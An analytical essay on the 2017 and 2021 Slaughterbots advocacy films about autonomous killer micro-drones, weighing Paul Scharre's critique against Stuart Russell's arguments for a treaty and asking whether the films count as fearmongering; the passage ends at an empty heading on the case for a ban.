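# The Slaughterbots films and the charge of fearmongering

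## What the two films show and why they were made

*Slaughterbots* is a short film about small, cheap drones that find and kill people without a human controlling them. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, to win support for a treaty against such weapons. It came out in November 2017 and runs for seven minutes and 47 seconds. FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in 2021. Both films are advocacy fiction, stories invented to win support for a policy. Critics accuse them of fearmongering, or arousing more fear than the evidence supports to win people to a cause. The defence analyst Paul Scharre called the first film effective propaganda and a failed argument. Whether that is fair depends partly on what the films show and why they were made.

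### Autonomous weapons, the CCW and FLI

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Russell, in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), compares this to a chess program. People write the program and start it, and then it picks the moves, often in positions nobody has seen before. It needs no self-awareness or ill will to do so. An autonomous weapon chooses its targets in the same sense, using what its camera picks up after launch, which the person who launched it could not have known.

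A remotely piloted drone may look the same from the ground as an autonomous weapon, but it isn't one, because a human flies it and chooses the target. Russell also excludes antimissile systems, which select their own targets but fire at missiles, not people. Everyday speech blurs these distinctions, and Russell told Crowder (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the film team kept saying "drones" for want of a better word. They knew this upset American officials, who did not want their remotely piloted aircraft included in treaty talks. "Slaughterbots" was one of ten or fifteen candidate names, and Russell thinks the production team came up with it.

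The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject. Its first meeting was in Geneva on 13–17 November 2017, and 86 countries attended, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban.

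FLI was founded in 2014. It tries to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI, by making grants, doing educational work and lobbying governments. Russell was one of its scientific advisers when the film came out.

### The 2017 film

The film opens with the chief executive of StratoEnergetics, an invented arms company, on stage launching a product in the style of a smartphone presentation. It is a quadcopter small enough to sit in his hand. It has face recognition, dodges attempts to catch it, and carries a small explosive charge. After a few tricks, it flies at a mannequin and blows open the skull. Vice describes the audience as clapping and laughing along. The executive stresses that the parts are ordinary, with cameras like those used for social media apps and face recognition like that on a phone.

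He then plays footage of the device killing several people and assures the audience that "these are all bad guys". To sell the product, he reverses the old slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. In the speech, quoted in TNW's *This fictional video about AI powered weapons*, he complains that people "get emotional, disobey orders, aim high", so the weapons should decide. He treats human compassion as a defect, whereas Human Rights Watch counted it as a check on the killing of civilians when it first wrote to Russell in 2013.

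The pitch then moves from one drone to many. Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet* describes a bomber flying over a city and dropping $25 million worth of drones, which descend as a coordinated swarm. The executive says this is "enough to kill half a city" and adds, "The bad half." A targeting profile on the screen has fields for age, sex, fitness, uniform and ethnicity. He claims that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that the customer need only describe the enemy, "release the swarm and rest easy".

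The film then cuts from the stage to news reports. Someone has used the drones to kill members of the US Congress, and Margaritoff (2017) notes in *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones* that investigators have no clear leads and no motive. Two men later release a swarm from a van. The drones fly into a university building and through a lecture hall, where they single out particular students and strike them in the head. A newsreader reports that the search for a motive has turned to social media and to a video, shared by the victims, that exposed corruption. Students who had not shared it survive. The attacks hit universities in several countries.

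The film then returns to the executive's sales pitch. He says a customer can use data, even just a hashtag, to find an enemy and target an evil ideology "right where it starts", and he points to his own head. The film never establishes who carried out the attacks. Margaritoff assumes that someone breached security and seized the drones, while Russell calls the atrocities unattributed. This uncertainty is part of the threat, because governments cannot punish or deter an attacker they cannot identify.

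Russell appears as himself for about forty seconds at the end. He tells viewers that the film is more than speculation, because engineers could make such weapons by "integrating and miniaturizing" existing technologies. He says AI could do enormous good, "even in defense", but that letting machines choose to kill people would be "devastating to our security and freedom". He adds that thousands of his fellow researchers agree, and that "the window to act is closing fast".

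Reports of the first of those sentences differ in one word. Common Dreams (2017), Xconomy and TNW all transcribed "miniaturizing", while some other reports have "militarizing". "Miniaturizing" has better support and suits the story, which depends on the device being small. The difference matters a little because "miniaturizing" means engineers still have to shrink the parts and fit them together, while "militarizing" would suggest that someone only has to arm gadgets already on sale.

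### Why Russell wanted a film

Russell had spent four years trying other methods. The Human Rights Watch letter of 2013 focused on accidents, such as a robot shooting a child holding a toy gun, and he came to see that focus as a strategic mistake. When he addressed the CCW delegates as an AI expert in 2015, he appealed to their self-interest instead.

Russell argued that once a weapon no longer needs a soldier or a pilot, it can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or an attack helicopter. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range. Factories could eventually make them very cheaply, and a regular shipping container could hold a million. Nobody has to supervise each one, so an attacker could send them all at once. Russell calls them scalable weapons of mass destruction because the death toll grows with the number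 launched.

Russell made the same point to Crowder with an example from software. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software contains a loop that repeats the same step for each customer, and when the company needs more capacity it buys more machines. If the decision to kill is handed to a machine, Russell said, "you can have as much death as you want". The argument also implies that an attacker needs autonomy only to launch drones by the tens of thousands. For a few dozen, Russell conceded, the attacker may as well use human pilots, who for now do the job better.

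The 2015 talk made Russell popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British. AI researchers who supported a treaty decided they needed more than slide presentations. In July 2015 they launched an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories called a military AI arms race a bad idea and asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", as quoted in *Researchers urge UN to ban autonomous weapons*, a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. The letter started with over a thousand researchers, and Russell later counted 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people among the signatories. Newspapers around the world covered it, and the *Financial Times* endorsed a ban.

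Even so, Russell found that people had the wrong weapon in mind. Journalists illustrated the subject with pictures of the Terminator, the humanoid killer of the Hollywood films, which led readers to treat it as science fiction. A very senior Defense Department official told Russell's group "with a straight face" that he had consulted his experts and that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the software that turns against humanity in the same films. Nobody in the group had been worried about that. Russell reasoned that if this official had no idea what they were talking about, probably no one else did either.

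In a statement to Gizmodo when the film came out, he also complained that government ministers and military lawyers were "stuck in the 1950s", still debating whether a machine can ever be truly autonomous while the technology for scalable weapons of mass destruction moved ahead. Synced (2017), a technology news site, had quoted him in July of that year calling mass-produced micro-drones "scalable WMDs". He wanted the film because he had been making this argument for some time and it was not getting through.

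These motives explain much of what the films show. The $25 million bomber scene illustrates the argument about numbers. The drones are tiny because Russell wanted to get rid of the Terminator image. They also hit exactly the people their owners mean to hit, including the students, which fits his view that campaigners had worried too much about machines making mistakes.

### Production, screening and audience

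Russell wrote a one-page treatment and then happened to meet people from Space Digital, a British film and effects company that could produce the film. By his own account, little of his treatment survived their rewriting, and the idea of the executive's product launch was entirely theirs. Matt Wood wrote the script and Stewart Sugg directed. FLI funded the film once the outline of the script was settled. The crew shot scenes at Hertfordshire University and in Edinburgh, where they could film armed police patrolling empty streets on a Sunday morning. When Crowder assumed that the drone in the mannequin scene was a remotely controlled model, Russell told him that every drone was computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand.

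Russell first showed the film on Monday 13 November 2017, the opening day of the expert group's meeting in Geneva. The screening was part of a side briefing held by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so some press reports wrongly credit the Campaign with producing the film. Russell also promoted a new website, and Toby Walsh, an AI professor from the University of New South Wales, spoke about new open letters from Australian and Canadian researchers. Cussins (2017) announced the release for FLI the next day in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*.

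Russell recalls the Russian ambassador asking angrily why they were discussing science fiction, since "such weapons cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years". The Lifeboat Foundation reposted an interview from the time of his 2021 Reith Lectures in which Russell remembers the man "sneering and sniffing" and gives the same figure. Both accounts are Russell's own, but they fit the positions that Wareham recorded that week, when Russia opposed any binding measure and Israel cited the "futuristic nature" of the weapons as a reason to go slowly. Many of Russell's AI colleagues made the opposite mistake and thought the executive's presentation was real.

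The film spread quickly outside the conference. On 5 December Crowder wrote of hundreds of thousands of hits on YouTube. The count had passed two million by the time Scharre published his critique later that month, and DW's *Should 'killer robots' be banned?* (2018) put it above 2.5 million in August 2018. The largest figure comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself. Its press release for the sequel, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), claimed over 70 million views but gave no breakdown. The jump from 2.5 million is so large that FLI was probably including copies on other platforms, in which case the two figures can't be compared to measure growth.

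### The 2021 sequel

FLI released the sequel, *if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, where member states would decide how to take the talks forward. Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* describes a series of invented news clips in which drones, and robots armed with automatic weapons, use face recognition to kill protesters and police, help with bank robberies and assassinate scientists. Unlike the first film, the sequel does not centre on a salesman.

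The second film differs from the first mainly in who the attackers are. In the first, unknown attackers get hold of a product made for armies. In the second, any group with a grudge or a plan can obtain the weapons. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of FLI, told Axios that the weapons in the film "are mainly going to be used by civilians on civilians", because they are small and cheap enough to spread. There is a slight tension between this and Russell's 2017 concession that small groups gain little from autonomy, though he had also expected such weapons to become easier for them to make.

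With the sequel, FLI also made a more definite request, for a new and legally binding prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. It took this request from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the neutral organisation that helps to develop the laws of war. The prohibition would leave room for other uses of autonomy. Russell had suggested a similar partial ban to Crowder in 2017, one that would cover antipersonnel weapons but might permit autonomous submarines or aircraft, which are less suited to mass killing. Jones (2021), in a *Special Newsletter* about the film, asked readers to sign an Amnesty International petition to their governments and announced a panel discussion with Russell, Tegmark and a Red Cross representative.

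FLI also used the press release to answer critics who had called the 2017 scenario unrealistic and technically unfeasible. It said that since then "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield" and that similar weapons were in development. This reply depends on a broad definition of slaughterbots as any weapons that use AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention, with no limits on size, price or number. FLI didn't name an incident. A few months later, Russell pointed to Libya, where according to a 2021 UN report Turkish-made Kargu drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. The current Kargu is as big as a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive. If it attacked on its own in Libya, the Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years was badly wrong. But the scenario the critics had called unrealistic was a million palm-sized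 drones sorting a city's population by face, which is very different from a few Kargu-sized drones chasing soldiers.

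## Is the scenario realistic? Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre had worked on autonomous weapons for years before the film came out. He is a former US Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. From 2009 to 2012 he led the Defense Department working group behind the US policy directive on autonomy in weapons, and he later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He did not oppose military robots. The Nation (2024) quotes a 2014 CNAS report in which he predicted that they would let armed forces "fight as a swarm", with many drones coordinating during one operation.

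Scharre's critique of the film, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on 22 December. Russell replied there on 23 January 2018 with three colleagues from FLI, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. Scharre closed the exchange on 1 February with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

Scharre accepted that the technology for the drone exists. He objected to what the film assumes about everything around it. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprints his list of four assumptions:

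- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons out of the hands of terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought four of the film's premises ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell's appeal at the end adds a fifth, that a treaty would help, which Scharre also rejected.

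The terrorist massacres in the film could happen only if all four assumptions held. A government that turned the drones on an enemy, or on its own citizens, would need only mass production and weak defences. So even if Scharre is right about terrorists, part of Russell's worry is still justified. Russell and his co-authors focused on scale in their reply, and still found it plausible that autonomous weapons "can become scalable weapons of mass destruction".

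### The drone itself

In April 2018 the Swiss government's Drones and Robotics Centre tested the film's claim that a tiny explosive charge could kill a person. Its staff set off a three-gram shaped charge, an explosive that focuses its force in one direction, against a model of a head and concluded that the chances of survival would be very small. The result supports the film's mannequin scene, but the test did not examine whether a drone could find a person's head.

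In December 2017, *The Economist* compared how the drones fly and coordinate in the film with the work of two US research programmes on tiny robots. One prototype weighed under 30 grams, but its own turbulence destabilised it near walls, a serious fault for indoor flight. Nobody could yet make drones coordinate as they do in the film. Even so, the magazine expected the idea to seem "a lot less fictional" by 2022. Russell was more confident, telling Crowder that building such drones needed good engineering but no research breakthroughs. He guessed that a wartime crash programme would take less than two years.

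The technology has since moved closer to what the film shows. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, an essay written four years into the war in Ukraine, describes fist-sized reconnaissance drones at the front and drones that, since 2022, have been able to map the inside of a building and find people there. Engineers would still have to fit all of this into one small, cheap weapon, which the essay treats as an integration problem, much as Russell did in 2017.

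### Would governments mass-produce them?

Scharre doubted that governments would build millions of micro-drones to use as weapons of mass destruction. Russell argues that an army that buys a million small drones for fighting inside buildings could also use them to kill a million civilians, so his argument about scale does not depend on what governments intend. But the film does show an executive offering a planeload of drones to kill half a city, and Scharre's objection applies to that scene.

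Governments want swarms. The US Defense Department flew an unarmed swarm of more than 100 micro-drones in 2016, as Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports. Its later Replicator programme is meant to field AI-based swarms in large numbers, and *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) treats the programme as a sign of a drastic shift towards machines that fight with little human control. In a more recent live-fire test in Florida, one soldier struck three targets at the same time, a very small step towards Russell's million drones per operator. According to the software company Auterion, whose account appears in Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, software handled navigation, formation and guidance, but the operator set the objectives and still authorised the strikes.

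In 2020 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that three years had passed since the film and nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones. An FLI author replied by pointing to Turkey's Kargu drone. The exchange is in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*.

The Kargu-2 is good evidence that a manufacturer was offering a drone capable of autonomous attack by 2020, but weak evidence that an army had used that capability. Russell writes that Kargus acted "autonomously" in Libya, but that word is his own. The UN panel wrote "remotely engaged", which would also fit a drone with a human at the controls. The panel did describe the Kargu-2 as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but it did not establish that anyone had used that mode in Libya or that an autonomous attack had killed anyone. More evidence may never come because,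 as Longreads notes, it is difficult to prove that a human wasn't in the loop somewhere.

The war in Ukraine has brought far more drones but, so far, surprisingly little full autonomy. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drones. Humans still pilot most of the small ones, by radio or fibre-optic cable, and AI takes over only for the last part of the attack. Armies keep the pilots because software can't reliably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. A government that didn't care whom it killed could do without that ability, but most governments have had little reason to build such a weapon.

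The great powers may have the least reason to build such weapons. Tegmark told TNW (2021) that militarily dominant countries would be "the biggest losers", because cheap weapons would erode their advantage. The essay on Ukraine likewise predicts that indiscriminate swarms will appeal mainly to weaker states that want a deterrent. Scharre is right that no government has openly built the weapon that the film's executive presents, but the motive he doubted is easier to imagine in a small, frightened state than in the Pentagon.

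### Do defences work?

The executive in the film calls his drones unstoppable. When Crowder asked whether that was salesmanship, Russell replied, "of course, he would say that", but added that he knew of no effective countermeasures. Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless against such drones a "farce". He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. The film does show larger drones blasting holes in walls to let the small ones in, but Scharre's answer was to add more layers of defence.

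He also told Breaking Defense (2019), a military news site, that he expected defences to grow with the danger, because a worse threat gives people more reason to pay for them. Russell had doubts about particular defences. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down fixed-wing drones, but only one at a time and after heating each for quite a while. Interceptor drones could work, but only if they were stationed in advance almost everywhere an attack might come.

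The war in Ukraine partly supports both men's arguments. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* estimates that about 75% of the drones made today never reach their targets. The most important defence has been jamming, which cuts the radio link to the pilot or confuses satellite navigation. Both armies responded with drones that trail up to 40 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and can't be jammed. Ukrainians have hung nets over miles of road. David Axe, who writes a newsletter on the war, describes a device with spinning razor wire that would cut the cables as they settle on the ground. He isn't sure it works, but he considers it typical of a war in which every measure meets a countermeasure.

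This history refutes the executive's claim. It is less reassuring about Russell's swarms, because jamming works mainly by cutting the link between a drone and its pilot, and an autonomous weapon has no pilot. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, one that relied on satellite navigation would still be open to interference. The remaining defences are mostly physical, and they protect a road or a base much better than a city. Buildings block the line of sight that guns and energy weapons need, small drones look like birds on radar, and somebody has to put up nets beforehand. Chicken wire would protect a lecture hall that already had it installed, but it would do little for a crowd in the street.

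### What $25 million would buy

The executive says that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, estimated that such a drone might cost $200, and at that price $25 million buys 125,000. Even if every drone killed one person, the claim would be true only of cities with 250,000 people or fewer. In a city of eight million, the drones would kill less than 2% of the population.

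Real weapons would be much less effective, and the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum gave reasons that include range and warning time. By the critic's account, the cheapest micro-drones can fly about 100 metres. That figure is probably too pessimistic, since a toy's stated range is usually the reach of its radio link, which an autonomous drone doesn't need. Consumer models that reach between one and eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars, and at $2,000 each, the same $25 million budget buys only 12,500. At 20 kilometres an hour, a drone takes half an hour to travel ten kilometres, and by then the noise of the first explosions and many phone messages would have alerted people. Most people are inside a building or a vehicle at any given moment, and they would only have to stay there until the batteries ran down.

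As a rough estimate, at the failure rate seen in Ukraine, a quarter of 125,000 drones, or 31,250, would get through. If one in five of those came within reach of somebody outdoors, 6,250 people would be at risk, and if half of them took shelter in time, the toll would be about 3,100.

The last two fractions are guesses, and multiplying them treats shelter and warning as separate when they overlap. The Ukrainian failure rate also comes from attacks on armies with jammers and nets, and an unprepared city would stop fewer drones. The FLI author assumed that half the drones would succeed, which doubles the result to 6,250. Even so, the critic's objections can reduce the executive's figure by a factor of 20 or 40, but the attack would still be at least as deadly as that of 11 September 2001.

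The FLI author called Scharre's analysis highly speculative, saying it assumed that attackers would improve little while defenders put layers of protection around every soft target. The author added that this protection would itself be a heavy burden. Scharre replied that anyone who imagines better attacks should imagine better defences too. Neither had data on how a city would fare in such an attack, and there is still none.

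### Could terrorists get them and use them?

Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, but he also wrote that "there is nothing we can do" to stop them turning hobbyist drones into crude autonomous weapons. Both claims can be true if the quality and number of weapons matter, since a group with a dozen improvised drones can commit murder but does not have the executive's swarm.

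The FLI author came close to agreeing. For attacks that kill a thousand people or more, the author thought smaller states making or buying the weapons were a greater risk than a rogue terrorist organisation. But weapons can still end up with terrorists. Manufacturers sell them into regions at war, and Syria has passed arms to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. The United States ran a programme, named after the senators Nunn and Lugar, to secure the weapons of the former Soviet Union. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, published a stronger claim, that terrorist groups could combine their experience of drones with better AI and acquire or develop autonomous weapons themselves.

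Prices have moved in the direction Russell feared. *Drones* (2024) finds that the war in Ukraine has not yet produced slaughterbots but has made precision strikes ten to a hundred times cheaper. Non-state groups and even individuals can now afford them. The Houthis in Yemen already fire Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design. These are much larger than anything in the film, but they show a state's drone technology passing to an armed group.

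Readers who commented on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* raised several obstacles besides price. They argued that terrorist groups have few first-rate engineers, and that intelligence services watch these groups closely, which makes it hard to hide a programme that needs repeated testing. They also pointed out that someone who wants to kill strangers can do it with a rifle or a truck. Other commenters replied that more money allows larger drone attacks, whereas suicide bombing is limited by the number of people willing to die. The essay's author conceded that terrorists would not be the first to have the technology.

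Scharre's doubt about coordinated attacks has less force against an autonomous weapon than against a human plot. Terrorists have rarely managed large coordinated attacks because they have to recruit, train and synchronise people without anyone revealing the plan. In a swarm, software would do the synchronising, which is why two men with a van can do so much damage in the film. But the two men would still need a supplier and a great deal of money, and they would have to keep the plan secret for months. There is no public record of a terrorist group killing people with an autonomous swarm.

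### Would a treaty help?

Scharre argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from improvising robotic weapons, and that it might not even cover the drones in the film, "which are actually fairly discriminate". The second objection concerns the laws of war, which forbid weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. The film's drones pick out their victims with great precision, so a treaty that relied only on that rule would not cover them. The ban that FLI asked for in 2021 avoids this problem because it would cover autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are.

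On improvised weapons, Russell and his co-authors called the claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive "inconsistent with the historical record". A few weeks before Scharre wrote, Russell had told Crowder that he favoured a comparison with chemical weapons. He said that anyone can find recipes for them online and that they are not complicated to make, but that nobody mass-produces them because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical companies helped to make the convention work, since they have to check who their customers are and report large orders. Russell wanted similar duties for drone makers, and he blamed the weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention partly on the lack of such an arrangement.

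Russell concedes that small attacks need no autonomy, which also helps his argument, because failing to stop small groups is then only a minor weakness in a treaty on autonomous weapons. He told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was already possible and that the barrier was mass production. No spy agency could find everyone who builds a few drones, but a treaty with inspections could keep countries and companies from openly producing swarms.

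Syria, which has used chemical weapons, is a hard case for this comparison. Robert J. Marks, an engineering professor who wrote the Mind Matters article, takes it as proof that treaties bind only the honourable. Russell considers it a success, because Syria made small amounts and other countries came down on it "extremely hard". If the aim is to prevent killing on the scale of a whole city, Russell has the stronger argument, though Syrians were still killed.

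The comparison is weaker when it comes to production. A company that receives an order for 500 tons of a nerve-gas ingredient has reason to be suspicious, but drones are made of parts that consumers buy, and any state can claim that its drones are for civilian use or ordinary combat. Sanctions have not cut Russia off from the chips it needs. Since 2022 the war has also created a huge industry making small armed drones. The treaty Russell wants would not restrict these drones, because humans fly them. The difference between such a drone and an autonomous weapon is mostly software, which an inspector can't see by walking around a factory. *The Economist* had been sceptical of arms control from the start. Borrowing a remark about the first atomic bomb, it said that the only secret worth keeping, that "the damn things work", was already out.

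The two sides did try to find common ground. Russell and Scharre both contributed to *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), which accepted that AI could also help armies obey the laws of war and spare non-combatants. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed banning any such weapon below a minimum weight and explosive payload. The proposed ban was modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams and which states still more or less observe. Such a rule would outlaw the film's drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft.

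Russell calls this better than nothing. He worries that it would accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, that manufacturers would keep testing the limit, and that a black market would develop. Inspectors would also still have to distinguish small autonomous drones from small piloted ones.

### Scharre's last article

In December 2017 Scharre called the film's future "very much science fiction". Six weeks later he was more conciliatory. He thanked Russell and his co-authors for a thorough reply and wrote that people can agree on what is technologically feasible and still disagree about how it will play out. He thought their differences had as much to do with politics and how institutions react to technology as with engineering.

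In the weeks before Scharre wrote, attackers had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected non-state groups to carry out more attacks of this kind, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that cooperate as a swarm. He thought it unlikely that such groups would ever have enough drones or skill for their weapons to be reasonably called "weapons of mass destruction".

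## What would make the film fearmongering

Scharre called the 2017 film a "piece of propaganda" and "science fiction", but neither label quite amounts to a charge of fearmongering. At the start of his critique, which CNAS excerpts on its website, he complained that the slick production "helps to gloss over its leaps of logic". He was objecting to the film's argument rather than to alarming scenarios as such. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he raised the possibility of a "flash war", in which opposing machines escalate faster than people can control, and compared it to flash crashes in financial markets.

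Peter Lee, a politics and ethics academic at the University of Portsmouth, came much closer to the charge. In a debate that The Conversation published soon after the film's release, he wrote that the film-makers were using their imagination to scare viewers into action. He likened the result to the panic that H. G. Wells's science fiction created in the early twentieth century. He thought over-dramatic films might well cause "panic and distress" when the public needed calm discussion. Stewart Sugg, the film's director, evidently didn't mind the remark about Wells, since he lists it among the press quotes on his website.

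Matt McFarland of CNN (2017) called the film a "sensationalistic turn" in a campaign that had relied on petitions and open letters in academic language. In their 2015 letter, the campaigners wrote of "armed quadcopters", and two years later they were warning of slaughterbots. McFarland attributed the change to the apparent gravity of the situation. He also expected the atrocities in the film, impossible in 2017, to become possible. Robert J. Marks was harsher, calling the producers "untutored Chicken Littles" in Mind Matters.

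Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, a member of a group campaigning for control of armed robots, opposed Lee in the debate. Wright knew that some people considered the film scaremongering, but he suggested seeing it less as a realistic portrayal of a future without a ban and more as "a wake-up call about how it could change conflicts". He expected small arms to remain the main instruments of political violence for some time. This is a good defence if viewers take the film as a warning rather than a forecast, but the people behind the film did not always present it that way.

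A film is fearmongering if it sets out to frighten people for a purpose and frightens them more than the evidence warrants. Nobody disputes the purpose, because Russell made the film to win support for a treaty. The dispute is over whether the fear is excessive, and showing that the film frightens viewers doesn't settle that. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) defends fear of autonomous weapons with an argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that fear is a useful guide because people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope to achieve. Kritski and Almeida also note that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped build public support for arms control. But fear guides people well only if they fear the right thing in roughly the right amount, so Jonas's argument doesn't excuse a film-maker who exaggerates.

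A film-maker can misuse fear by stating falsehoods, making a remote possibility look likely, hiding which parts are invented, or using the fear to promote a remedy that doesn't follow from it. People who argue about fearmongering often fail to distinguish these. Wright, for instance, answers the charge by pointing out that the necessary technologies exist, but Lee mainly doubts that anyone would bother to use them.

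### The factual claims

Invented characters speak most of the lines in the film, and writing a lie for a villain isn't lying. Russell's closing appeal is different because he speaks as himself, a scientist, about technology he says already exists.

Russell was mostly right about the technology. When he prepared his 2015 talk for the CCW, he found that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners expected autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years. His robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops". The Russian ambassador who scoffed at the film in 2017 gave much the same estimate as the campaigners. The Kargu drone suggests that the roboticists were closer, at least for larger weapons. Russell also had good reason to think the job was easier than it looked, since a weapon can fail far more often than a self-driving car and still be useful. He told Crowder that even 50 percent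 reliability would be fine.

The claim that nobody can stop the drones is harder to judge. "They cannot be stopped" is a salesman's boast, as Russell told Crowder, but Lee quotes it as the film's own warning, and Marks reads the film the same way. When a writer gives a character a false boast, the plot usually shows that it is false. Here the plot supports the salesman, since the drones get through the walls and kill the students. Marks quotes a cry of "We can't defend ourselves!", and Russell doesn't correct the impression in his appeal at the end.

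The film shows no effective countermeasures because Russell knew of none, though he told Crowder that some of the work on them was secret and that he knew nothing about it. His answer was honest, but viewers were left with the stronger claim that no effective countermeasures exist. The executive's line about killing half a city is also overstated, since the arithmetic fails for any large city, and nobody in the film corrects it.

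Weber, in *Artificial intelligence and the socio-technical imaginary*, questions whether drones can be autonomous machines without human influence. The drones in the film illustrate her point. They find the students through social media, but somebody chose that criterion, and programmers wrote the categories into which the software sorts people. Weber still welcomes the film as more realistic than Hollywood's evil superintelligence. But her point counts against Russell's closing phrase about letting machines choose to kill. In the film, the drones' customers decide what kind of person should die and the machines find the individuals, so a viewer who leaves afraid of the machines has overlooked the people who use them.

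### How likely the massacre looks

Scharre accepted that engineers could build the drone but doubted that the massacres would follow. A story is a poor way to convey this difference between what is possible and what is likely, because it depicts one outcome in detail and can't easily show how likely that outcome is.

Lee's case against the film is mostly about those odds. He asks why anyone would pay to develop lethal micro-drones when killers have cheaper means. A gunman in Las Vegas killed at least 59 people in a few minutes, and terrorists in Europe have murdered dozens with ordinary vehicles. He writes that 850,000 people were killed in Rwanda in three months in 1994, mainly with machetes and garden tools.

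The first two examples are good reasons to doubt that terrorists need slaughterbots. Rwanda is a poor one, because killing on that scale with machetes took a great many willing people. Russell worries about a weapon that would make such people unnecessary. Wright likewise found it easy to imagine a "selective cull" of a city in a sectarian or ethnic conflict.

The campaigners were inconsistent about how likely they thought the film's scenario was. Russell tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation" and that they can still prevent "the future you just saw". The campaign also set up a website for StratoEnergetics, the fictional arms company. The site's FAQ, which the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes in *Slaughterbots Video Shows Future of Autonomous Drone Weaponry*, describes the film as a glimpse of where current trends are "likely to take us" without a ban. That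 forecast is hard to reconcile with Wright's reading.

Yet in the 2020 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, the FLI author wrote that the makers had meant the film to be "speculative". Russell uses the same word for his scenario of a million drones in a shipping container.

These statements are compatible, because the components were real and the mass attack was speculative. But Russell says "more than just speculation" straight after the attacks without specifying which part he means, so most viewers will apply it to everything they have just watched. The critics therefore have a fair complaint about likelihood. Russell didn't need to suggest that the attacks were likely, since even a small chance of killing on that scale would be reason enough to want a treaty.

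### Taking the sales pitch for real

Russell's AI colleagues believed the product launch was real, which he takes as a sign of how far the technology had come by 2017. He has a point, because experts would probably have spotted an impossible drone. But their belief also shows how well the production company imitated a technology launch.

Members of the public had the same trouble. A little over a month after the film's release, when it had 2.1 million views, many viewers were wondering whether the weapons existed, and *Slaughterbots Video Shows Future of Autonomous Drone Weaponry* gave the verdict "Fiction!" The beginning of the film shows the address of the StratoEnergetics site, which described the benefits of killer robots at length and disclosed only in its questions and answers that it wasn't real. Danaylov (2017), in *Must Watch*, called the site "creepy" and added a winking face, so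 at least some people who followed the subject understood that it was fake.

Viewers who watched to the end had a fair chance of realizing the film was fiction, because Russell appears and calls it a short film. People who saw only the opening, or a clip of it, were more likely to be fooled, since the product launch is the part that most resembles a genuine recording. But their mistake was only about whether a company was selling the drone, and a quick search would correct it. Viewers who knew the film was fiction could still leave with an exaggerated idea of the danger, which a fact-checker would not correct by labeling the film fiction.

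In the notes to a University of Bergen catalogue of works about machine vision, two cataloguers disagree about whether the film is science fiction. One rejects the label because people have claimed that engineers could build the drones today. The other thought a near future full of micro-drones was still science fiction.

### From the danger to a ban

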